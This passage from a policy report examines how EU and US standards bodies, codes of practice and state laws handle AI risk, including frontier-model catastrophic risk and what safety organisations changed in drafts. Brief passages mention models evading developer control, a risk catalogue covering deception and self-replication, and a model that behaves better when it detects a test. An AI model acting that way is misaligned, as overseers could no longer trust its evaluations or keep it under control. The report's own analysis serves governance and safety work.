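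The complainant, Corporate Europe Observatory, wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission refused, arguing that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that provide AI systems. This is an argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against publishing who employs each expert. About publishing employers, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

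By April 2026 the European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had explained how it monitors the drafting, but she was not satisfied on transparency. The Commission had argued that no overriding public interest could require the release of minutes and drafts. She pointed out in her letter asking for a meeting, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on that question. She wanted to know what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open.

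The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, and noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, let alone CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. An outsider will probably still have to join a national committee to find out who is resisting a clause in the current drafts.

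### Pressure for stronger text

The main pressure against process requirements comes from the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, which rules out arbitrary choices and calls for tests that show compliance in an "objectively verifiable manner". A clause that only requires the provider to consider missed emergency calls fails both criteria. So does a clause that requires a test but doesn't specify its size, because the provider can choose 20 calls or 2,000. A limit of 1 missed call in 200, with a described test, would pass.

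But a limit of 1 in 5 would be just as clear and reproducible. To reject it, the Commission would have to decide that it offers too little protection, and the Act gives no figure to compare it with. The checklist is therefore better at removing vague clauses than lenient ones. It also allows some process requirements. EN 18286 is mostly about a company's procedures, and the Commission cited it anyway, presumably because Article 17 requires procedures.

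Commission officials applied the same checklist in their February 2025 review of the drafts and criticised the "level of granularity of technical requirements". They did not say whether the drafts had too much detail or too little, but the Commission's criteria suggest too little. The Commission says the review showed the experts where the gaps were. Outsiders cannot check how far the working groups filled them, because the earlier drafts remain confidential.

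Committee members can also use the consensus rule to stop a text from getting weaker. According to the expert active in both committees, large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. Other members thought it fitted the AI Act badly. In the end, the committee agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what matched the Act and departing from the rest. The expert also recalled that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's concept of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it under a law that protects people's rights.

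This was a success, but it used up more than a year of work on quality management. The opponents also had the Act's text and the Commission on their side. A delegate who objects to a vague clause that the Act does not clearly rule out will have much less support.

Deadlock also hurts some members more than others. A company that would welcome another postponement of its duties can threaten to hold out more believably than a consumer group that wants the tests to start.

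### When process requirements improve safety

Some failures, such as fatal crashes of driverless cars, are too rare for any affordable test to measure. For these, a process requirement may be the best anyone can write. A committee can require an independent review of the design, a way to report near misses, and someone with authority to switch the system off. Such requirements also tend to stay relevant longer than numerical limits when the technology changes quickly.

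How well a process requirement works depends largely on what happens to the information it produces. Suppose the clause on emergency calls set no limit on missed calls, but required a test on at least 600 urgent calls, run by someone outside the company, and a table of misses by language for every buyer. An ambulance service could then see that one supplier's software misses 1 in 400 urgent calls and another's misses 1 in 60. The service would set the threshold that the committee could not agree on. Regulators' measurements of emissions may have helped ISO 14001 succeed at American facilities in the same way.

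It also matters whether the people who find a problem can do anything about it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires the makers of the most capable ones to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A manager who owns the risk of a release may want to meet a deadline, but a separate assurance team with its own computers can rerun a test that gave a worrying result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, notes that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. That makes them plausible, but it is not evidence that dividing responsibility this way prevents accidents.

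Process requirements do the least good when the same company chooses the test, judges the result and keeps the record to itself. Shrishak gives the example of a firm that takes every prescribed step to detect and address bias in its data. Its system can comply with the law, he says, "and then the harm may still be there".

Galvagna suggested that a public benchmarking institute could take up the questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. The committee would then write the test method and a public body would set the limit, much as legislators did for noisy boats. The EU has not given any body the job of setting limits for high-risk systems, but a delegate can still prepare for it. In the emergency-call example, the delegate would give up the 1 in 200 limit if necessary but hold out for the size of the test, the outside tester and the table of misses. A regulator could later add a limit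 to that clause in one sentence, whereas a clause that only required providers to consider the risk would need a new test method first.

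## How far standards cover catastrophic risks from frontier models

Many safety-minded experts worry mostly about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, or about models that escape human control. Harmonised standards have the clearest legal force of any AI standards, but so far they cover systems other than frontier models. Even a strict limit on missed emergency calls, for example, would not stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

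### The scope of the Commission's request

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requests standards on ten subjects, all in support of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It leaves out the duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models, which are in a separate chapter of the Act.

The request is for standards that reduce the risks of high-risk systems "in view of their intended purpose". That phrase fits hiring software, which has one purpose, but a frontier model has many, and its worst uses are ones its developer never intended. To cover such models, drafters would need different tests as well as a wider scope.

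Suppose a company builds hiring software on a frontier model. The software is a high-risk system, so the company must check that it ranks applicants accurately and fairly. The same model might be able to explain how to make a virus more contagious, but no test on job applications would reveal this. The model's developer has no duties under the high-risk rules unless it sells a high-risk system itself.

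The high-risk standards have some bearing on large accidents. Software that helps keep a power grid or water supply safe counts as high-risk, and its failure could harm many people. Companies that build such software on a frontier model will ask the developer how the model was tested and where it fails. But their questions will be about the grid or the water supply, and they have little reason to ask what a terrorist could do with the model.

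### No standards yet for general-purpose models

The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission has not published a request for them as of early December 2026, and JTC 21 has no public draft. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission chose to delay the standards and try out the existing code of practice first.

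JTC 21 could not easily have started a European standard on loss of control by itself. On 30 September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Any such project proposed during the pause has to wait until the requested standards have been through their public enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments.

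The Commission could add general-purpose models to its standards requests in 2027, since it will be writing requests anyway, but nothing public indicates that it plans to. Its current request expires on 28 February, and the Commission may have to extend or replace it if drafts are still unfinished. It also still has to request the combined standards for AI in regulated products.

### What the code of practice requires

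Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. They have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if the model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

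Under the safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a framework describing how it will assess and manage systemic risks. It must always consider four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, the developer defines tiers, usually in terms of what the model can do, and decides which level of risk is acceptable. It then tests the model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and allows a margin for error. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. By the time of release, it must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its reasons.

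The duties continue after release. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are enough to run the model). Developers must also promote a "healthy risk culture", according to the European Commission's analysis of the code.

The code names the two dangers that safety-minded experts tend to care about most. It also contains a rule for stopping, which EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 lack for frontier models. Its main weakness is that the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. If one company tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster and another only 1 in 100,000, both could follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The AI Office can challenge the company with the higher tolerance, but the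 code sets no numerical limit that the Office could cite.

The rules on outside evaluators leave another gap, because a developer could choose an evaluator that is friendly or has too little expertise. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on this problem and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Standards bodies have long experience with rules for auditors and laboratories, so an expert could probably do useful work here without first settling how dangerous AI is.

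### Who signed, and what signing is worth

By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers were on the initial list.

Companies that refuse must still show in some other adequate way that they comply with the law. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,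 whichever is higher.

A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Commission points out that only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity. In practice, the difference may be small for now. The Commission endorsed the code, so its AI Office, which enforces the duties, would find it awkward to fine a company for following it.

The difference would matter more if the EU adopted a standard weaker than the code. The Act lets developers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published. The standard would then become the safest legal option, and the Commission could not refuse to cite it just because it was weaker than the code. If the members of JTC 21 could not agree on outside evaluation and made it optional, a developer that had accepted outside evaluators under the code could drop them, follow the standard and have better legal protection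 than before.

A safety-minded expert should not necessarily want the Commission to request a standard for frontier models soon. The independent academics who led the drafting of the code produced a fairly demanding text, and a committee working by consensus might not match it. If the Commission does request a standard, the case for joining JTC 21 will become much stronger, because someone will have to argue for keeping what the code already contains.

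### What SC 42 and ETSI are working on

SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité. None of the project titles that ETUC listed in November 2025 mentions frontier models or catastrophic risk. ETUC selected projects of interest to civil society, so its list may omit purely technical ones, but it would probably have included a project on catastrophic risk.

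A few SC 42 projects come close to the subject. The ISO proposal for guidance on the risks of generative AI names copyright infringement, users who mislead a system through their feedback, and attacks through prompts, all of which are much smaller than catastrophic risks. It also argues that nobody should have to manage a risk at a stage of the system's life they do not control. That makes sense for frontier models, because a company that rents a model cannot remove dangerous knowledge from it.

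Another project, still at a preliminary stage in January 2026, would cover the evaluation and governance of large language models. ISO/IEC describes its scope as excluding proprietary models and concentrating on open ones. Unless the members change this, the standard would not apply to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It would cover the most capable open models, which matter for misuse because developers cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them. But the scope mentions bias and security, not weapons or loss of control.

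SC 42 is also developing documents on red teaming and on reporting AI incidents. Their titles don't mention a particular danger, but a frontier developer could use either document. For example, a rule that testers must report how much effort they spent would help whether they were testing a model for insults or for instructions on making nerve gas. Experts concerned about catastrophic risks can probably contribute more to these methods than to SC 42's documents on ethics or governance.

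ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, has worked mainly on the security of AI systems. In April 2025 it published a specification of baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI, based on a voluntary code the British government had issued that January. It has since turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard covers attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data, but not loss of control or mass-casualty weapons. It could still reduce catastrophic risk a little by making model weights harder to steal, since someone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards. The April specification also shows that a standards body can adopt a finished text within months if the text is not very controversial.

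### The American project on frontier AI

The clearest exception to this pattern is in the United States. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI, the American member of ISO, invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join the project INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". INCITS, which runs the project, develops information technology standards, and its AI committee represents the United States in SC 42.

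The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and the whole process of managing their risks. ANSI's June 2026 announcement names advanced cybersecurity and biological threats but not loss of control, although the committee's chair refers to "increasingly autonomous and capable systems". Someone who joined early could try to get loss of control into the text, and could cite both the EU's code and California law to support the addition.

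The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI companies, publicly supports the project, and its director moderated a July session about it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. As with the MLCommons benchmarks, the companies' involvement makes them more likely to use the resulting standard, but it also lets them write one that they already meet.

The Frontier Model Forum has workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on AI security and on company safety frameworks. None is named after loss of control, though the one on frameworks may well cover it. The Forum's reports are not standards, and competitors outside the Forum have no vote on them.

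### Government institutes and voluntary commitments

NIST has a centre that tests advanced AI and works with developers on standards. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a NIST draft, opened for public comment in November 2026. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that a September order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" ("SI") instead of "AI". Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

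To measure uplift, researchers might give two groups of students the same difficult laboratory task and let only one group use the model. If 30% of the students with the model succeed and 10% of the others do, the model has added 20 percentage points. A developer that tested only the students with the model might attribute all of their successes to it, or none of them. An agreed method would therefore be valuable for judging misuse, but it would help much less with loss of control, where the danger is what a model does by itself.

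NIST had already drafted guidance, AI 800-1, on the misuse of powerful models. In its comments on the draft, GovAI, the research centre where Cihon wrote his report, urged NIST to include practices from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is taking a similar approach. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices AISI considers most urgent, which it hopes will later inform formal standards. AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. It also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development. Harmonised standards concern systems that a company sells or puts into service, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before any such standard applied.

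The institutes also belong to an international network that has run joint tests of AI models. The network does not issue standards, and its exercises have mostly been about testing methods, such as how to test a model in several languages. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggested that a small group of like-minded countries would be best placed to agree on safety thresholds for frontier models, because such a group could act quickly and had the expertise. The paper rated a globally inclusive body like SC 42 high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise.

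The American government has also dealt with developers directly, without going through a standards committee. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations in July over how companies should release advanced models. By October the White House and several leading companies had issued a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation.

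These dealings may matter more than any published standard. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, a government is already deciding which models the public gets, and developers cannot look up the criteria. A good standard could supply them if the administration were willing to use it.

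### State laws that mention standards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives standards a modest legal role. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

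SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers both misuse and loss of control, and the law also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally.

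A company does not have to adopt any particular standard. It could write that it reviewed ISO/IEC 42001 and considers its own policy sufficient. But if it writes that it follows a standard, it has to do so, or California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If INCITS publishes its framework with a requirement for outside testing before release, a developer that promises to follow the framework and then skips the test would be breaking California law. A developer that ignores the framework would still have to publish its approach to standards, which journalists and competitors could compare with those of other companies.

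New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and ARI counted three states with such laws by August 2026. These laws give the American project a better connection to frontier developers than any European standard now has. They work by exposing companies to embarrassment and holding them to their promises, so their effect depends on how much the companies promise.

### Do standards move the leaders?

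A few years after his report, Cihon acknowledged that standards mostly raise the minimum level of safety by spreading the leading companies' practices, and can't easily influence those companies. Nobody yet has a fully reliable method for alignment that a standard could describe. He thought that using standards to push the leading companies on alignment would be possible, but a departure from the usual role of standards. He was open to a separate standards organisation for AI safety, and suggested regularly surveying experts on which practices were mature enough to standardise.

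The objection is mostly right, but it understates the value of raising the minimum level of safeguards. A model's danger depends on what it can do, so one that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if another company built a similar model a year earlier. If the first company worked out good safeguards, a standard could get the second to use them.

A standard can also make it harder for a leading company to weaken its safety requirements, because the company would need a committee's agreement to change the standard. Companies can quickly rewrite their own policies, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

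Even the leading companies are stronger in some areas than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve company frameworks and concluded that companies could score higher by matching what others already do. It also found that vague wording, details left for later and thin descriptions of governance made the frameworks better suited to internal use than to outside accountability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found substantial differences between policies. For example, those of xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most others.

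Suppose one leading company uses outside testers, a second has strict security for its model weights and a third has published precise limits. A standard that required all three practices would make all three companies safer, even though it contained nothing new. But each company would have to add two practices, so each would have a reason to object to those requirements. If the committee kept only what all three companies already did, the standard would be empty. The consensus rule makes that outcome more likely, and a delegate without a stake in any of the companies would be well placed to argue for including all three practices.

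### From company policy to standard

Supporters of standards work can reply that later standards will draw on codes and company frameworks, so the gap in current standards is temporary. Some evidence from outside frontier safety supports this. ETSI based its cybersecurity standard on a British government code, and a proposed SC 42 standard on testing generative AI builds on Singapore's testing tools, according to w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026).

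For frontier models, the best idea to trace is the capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which a model's developer strengthens the safeguards or stops.

| Date | Document | Treatment of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company promises stronger safeguards at set levels of capability |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Developers promise to define thresholds for intolerable risk |
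| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Signatories define risk tiers and continue only if they judge the risk acceptable |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds |
| June 2026 | INCITS 594202x | ANSI invites participants to join the project |

The idea took 22 months to get from one company's policy into a code that supports EU law, about two years to get into a statute, and 33 months to reach even the start of a dedicated standards project. Company frameworks did become source material, as the reply predicts, but officials and legislators used them before the standards committees did. An expert who wanted to influence thresholds between 2023 and 2025 would have done better to work on a company's policy, the Seoul commitments or the code.

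The rules also influence company policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can copy freely. It draws mainly on the EU's code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of company policies. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta's early 2025 framework did not cover loss of control. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code, but it is large enough to be subject to SB 53, which also covers loss of control. The law may have prompted the change, though Meta could also have decided that its newer models made the risk more realistic. If the law did prompt it, written rules can change at least a leading developer's published policy.

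The next step is to connect this material with existing standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), an Oxford memo, compares company frameworks with international risk management standards and examines how each could strengthen the other. Its contributors include people from MLCommons, the Standards Council of Canada and Britain's AI Standards Hub, so some people in standards work already know the frameworks well.

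At every stage so far, developers have kept the right to set their own thresholds. If the INCITS committee copies this arrangement, its standard will add little for companies that already follow the EU's code. It could add a great deal by specifying a common test of whether a model gives dangerous biological help, and the result at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. Under SB 53, every large developer would then have to explain publicly how it approaches such standards. The companies that support the project might resist a common threshold, but they could hardly argue that thresholds are unworkable when they have already promised to set their own.

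## What safety-minded participants report having changed

Since 2023, several organisations that worry about catastrophic AI risk have been trying to persuade other members of standards working groups to accept stricter tests. They hold some senior posts and have written a lot of text, but it is hard to find a clause in a published standard that any of them can claim credit for.

Claims of success vary in strength, so it helps to place them all on one ladder:

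1. **Took part:** someone from the organisation joined the committee's work.
2. **Submitted text:** they proposed wording.
3. **Text accepted:** the working group put that wording into a draft.
4. **Standard published:** the wording was still there at publication.
5. **Standard cited or adopted:** the Commission cited the standard, or a government or company took it up.
6. **Developer conduct changed:** a developer tested, built or withheld something because of the wording.

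The ladder measures the progress of a particular change, not of the whole standard. The Commission has cited EN 18286, for example, but a delegate would have got no further than submitting text if the group had rejected all of their proposals.

### SaferAI and the European risk management standard

James Gealy spent 15 years testing and operating spacecraft before becoming head of standards at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing the risks of advanced AI. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) lists three roles. He co-edits JTC 21's risk management standard, prEN 18228. He also edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, SC 42's document on benchmarks and red teaming, and leads a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* confirms the first two roles.

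These are probably the most senior standards posts anyone from an AI safety organisation holds. An editor prepares the drafts and often chooses the wording of what the group has agreed, but cannot keep a requirement the group rejects.

SaferAI describes its results only in general terms. On a recruitment page, it claimed "significant contributions" to managing the risks of large language models through its combined work in JTC 21, an American consortium and an OECD task force, but identified no specific clause. BlueDot Impact's *Inside SaferAI*, an event announcement, calls the work on the two standards "standards leadership" and also identifies no clause.

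The draft itself gives some clues. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces parts of the 71-page version that went to public enquiry in May 2026. The draft defines risk in terms of harm to people, and it is explicitly not for managing the risks organisations face. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. The drafters also added a note to the AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", saying such misuse can be intentional. This makes it harder for a provider to ignore people who abuse its system on purpose.

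A safety researcher would welcome that note, but there is no public record of who proposed it, and the foreword credits only JTC 21. It could have come from Gealy, from a security specialist, or from someone who had seen the same problem in another industry. The influence of medical device standards is easier to trace, because the draft cites ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, for its definition of a "risk management file".

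Many other people worked on the text. In September 2024 ETUC published JTC 21's internal dashboard, which named Renaud di Francesco as the editor of the risk management standard. Gealy apparently became co-editor later, but he may already have been contributing as an ordinary expert. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* lists two more experts with EU-funded fellowships, one of them a convenor, and StandICT.eu's *Bruno Banelli* describes another fellowship for the same draft.

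The draft standard does not specify acceptable levels of risk and leaves them to providers. In April 2024, several civil society organisations called for numerical limits on risk at a workshop that SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute held on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to ETUC. But the final code also left those limits to developers.

ISO/IEC 42119-8 is at an earlier stage, and ISO lists it as an approved work item with a working draft. Its scope covers quality assessment, "which encompasses safety", so delegates have a basis for proposing safety tests. SaferAI is associated with the project, but MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026) presents it as Singapore's initiative, and MLCommons says it is actively contributing. These accounts can all be true, but they make it difficult to say whose idea any particular test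 was.

Gealy's preliminary project could eventually matter more for frontier models than prEN 18228, which supports the rules for high-risk systems. Committees use preliminary projects to explore a subject before committing to write a standard, so for now Gealy's is mainly an opportunity to propose text.

SaferAI has clearly taken part in drafting the European standard. An editor almost certainly submitted text too, and the drafting group probably accepted some of it, but public evidence does not show which parts.

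SaferAI's strongest claim to have influenced a developer concerns work outside the standards committees. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder said that the organisation co-wrote the risk management framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (Campos, 2025). If so, SaferAI influenced what G42 promised to do, though not necessarily what it did. SaferAI advised the company directly and did not need the agreement of any national standards body.

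Adam Gleave, an outside funder, wrote on the funding platform Manifund that SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management and standards, and gave it most of his remaining budget of about $125,000. He also worried that its inexperienced leadership team had taken on too many kinds of work. According to the grant write-up, AI companies were lobbying against safety standards proposed by civil society, so many of SaferAI's initiatives could fail even if it did them well. Gleave assessed SaferAI's reputation and prospects but did not credit it with changing any standard.

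### The AI Standards Lab's risk catalogue

The AI Standards Lab began in March 2023 as a pilot project led by Koen Holtman at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work on AI safety projects. Researchers often describe a danger in a form that a standards committee can't use, such as a long paper with no definitions or requirements. The Lab aimed to rewrite this material in a usable form on the researchers' behalf.

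AI Standards Lab said in a recruitment post that its staff would review the safety literature and turn it into "risk checklists" using a style guide. Each checklist would cover sources of risk, the harms they could cause and ways to reduce them. The Lab would then submit the checklists to JTC 21. It planned to hire two or three full-time analysts for 8 to 12 months, at $25 to $35 an hour.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a $200,000 grant to the Lab to develop AI standards and risk management frameworks. At the advertised rates, that would pay for about 5,700 to 8,000 hours of analysts' time. The grant shows that a funder found the plan promising, but not that a committee used the results.

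In October 2024, the Lab published its main product, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI. It covers training, testing, release and cybersecurity, as well as several dangers that safety researchers emphasise, including deception, self-replication and help with weapons.

Suppose a paper shows that a model behaves better when it detects a test. To turn this finding into a catalogue entry, a writer would label it a "risk source", give it a short title and explain it in the style of a dictionary or introductory textbook. The writer could add a separate entry for a way to reduce the risk, marking it "experimental" if researchers did not yet know its drawbacks.

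The entries do not specify when companies should use a measure. This was deliberate, because a committee can more easily agree on what a danger is than on who must deal with it. The drawback is that copying an entry into a standard does not create a requirement. It could still have some legal effect, since it is harder for a company to claim it did not know about a hazard on a published list. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that knowledge of the listed risk sources should already count as part of the state of the art.

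There is some outside evidence that the Lab's approach reached JTC 21. In May 2024, ETUC reported in its newsletter that Holtman had written a style guide to help newcomers contribute to a "Risk Catalogue", which the working group planned to include as an annex to the risk management standard. Experts could share the guide outside the committee, so people without a seat could help write contributions. The newsletter invites readers to submit items, so Holtman or a colleague may have supplied this one. But JTC 21's inclusiveness task group reviews the newsletter's contents, which makes the report stronger evidence than the Lab's own post.

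In December 2025, ETUC reported that the working group had set aside earlier contributions to the catalogue to finish the risk management standard sooner, and would return to them in a separate project in 2026. The Lab's texts were probably among those contributions, but ETUC did not name the contributors in the newsletter.

The draft that went to enquiry in May 2026 does have an annex with examples of hazards and the harms they can lead to. According to the table of contents, the annex takes up about five pages, while the Lab's published catalogue runs to more than 40. The annex is informative, meaning it contains no requirements. The working group may have kept a small part of the original plan, or it may have written new examples.

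In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed a technical report called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management" among JTC 21's unfinished projects. The catalogue may have moved to this report. A technical report cannot give a presumption of conformity, so the catalogue would have less legal force there than in an annex that supported a requirement in the harmonised standard.

The Lab had therefore probably submitted text, and the working group had accepted the idea of a catalogue before postponing it. The style guide may be a more lasting contribution because it could help other experts write usable proposals, but nobody has published how many have used it.

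### Berkeley's profiles for general-purpose AI

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, published its own guidance instead. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework applies to all kinds of AI, and a "profile" adapts it to a particular kind. The group's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adapts the framework to models that can do many tasks, and draws on ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on risk.

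The group did not need a committee's agreement, so it could cover severe risks and revise the text quickly. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes version 1.1 as the first annual update. Funders have supported the work. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended $713,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to develop risk management frameworks and analyse AI standards, and it recommended another $200,000 for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

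CITRIS calls the profile a standard, but no recognised standards body has approved it. The profile is also easy to confuse with NIST's own profile for generative AI.

The best-documented way for the profile to reach a committee is through the AI Standards Lab, which planned to convert relevant sections into contributions for JTC 21. The plan shows that another safety organisation found the profile useful, but not that JTC 21 received those sections. If it did, they may have been set aside with the rest of the catalogue. Companies can also use the profile directly, but the evidence of its influence on a formal standard is limited to this plan to submit text.

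### Consumer groups, trade unions and others

Other public-interest organisations have worked on these standards with different aims. A consumer group may want to stop an insurer's software from overcharging disabled people, and a trade union may want to protect workers from unfair automated decisions. These are good reasons to join JTC 21, but achieving these aims would not necessarily make a frontier model less likely to cause a catastrophe. These organisations are still a useful comparison because they face similar obstacles.

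| Organisation | Main concern | Reported contribution | Highest step supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | Work on EN 18286 from the beginning; papers on AI standards and product life cycles | Submitted text |
| ETUC | Workers | Comments on the risk and quality management drafts; proposals for the bias standard | Submitted text |
| Equinet | Equality and non-discrimination | Papers on human oversight | Submitted text |
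| ForHumanity | Independent audits of AI | Liaison with JTC 21; attended its November 2025 plenary | Took part |
| MLCommons | Measuring AI performance and safety | Benchmarks cited in two standards on AI testing | Standard published |

ANEC's claim is the easiest to overrate, because EN 18286 is now published and cited. CEN-CENELEC's account describes ANEC calling for clear requirements to strengthen consumer protection and accountability, but does not identify a requirement that ANEC added or saved. ANEC has nevertheless put real effort into the work. Its *Ongoing and past projects* describes a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, and a checklist that civil society groups can use to comment on drafts from a fundamental rights perspective.

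ETUC has given more precise accounts of what it submitted. Its task force met on 13 June 2025 to review the drafts on risk and quality management, and sent the working group a consolidated set of comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. During a five-week consultation in 2026, ETUC proposed extra guidance on reducing bias, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. Neither account describes what the committee did with the proposals. By December 2025, more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management standard were competing for the drafters' attention.

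The risk management draft contains wording that these organisations would probably support. It classes everyone under 18 as vulnerable, describes advocacy groups and other bodies that can speak for affected people, and has an annex on fundamental rights. But the AI Act itself protects fundamental rights and requires providers to consider children, so the drafters would have had to deal with these subjects even if no campaigner had attended.

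The contribution of Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer, is easier to trace. She created PLOT4ai, a library of threats from AI systems, and ETUC said in May 2024 that the working group was using it to fill the planned risk catalogue. The group later postponed that catalogue. Barberá also worked on the risk management and cybersecurity standards with EU funding, as StandICT.eu's *Expert contribution on Artificial Intelligence at CEN/CENELEC JTC21* describes.

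MLCommons has the best evidence in the table, because anyone with a copy of the two testing standards can check whether they cite its benchmarks. But the citations are not binding, so an organisation can reach a high step on the ladder with a change that has little effect on safety.

### JTC 21's 2024 decision to write its own standards

In September 2024, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context". This was probably the committee's most consequential choice for anyone who wanted the standards to focus on harm to people, since the risk guidance from ISO/IEC's SC 42 starts from an organisation's own objectives.

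JTC 21 normally prefers international work. In slides from May 2024, Hilding and Fischer, consultants at the Danish standards body, presented the "international first" principle and the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN can develop standards together. According to JTC 21's dashboard, though, "homegrown" European standards are sometimes necessary or more efficient.

The effect is visible in the draft of prEN 18228, which defines risk as the AI Act does and puts ISO 31000, the source of the other approach, in an informative annex. A joint project could have reached the same definition, but only if SC 42's members had agreed to it, including those from countries with no reason to follow the AI Act.

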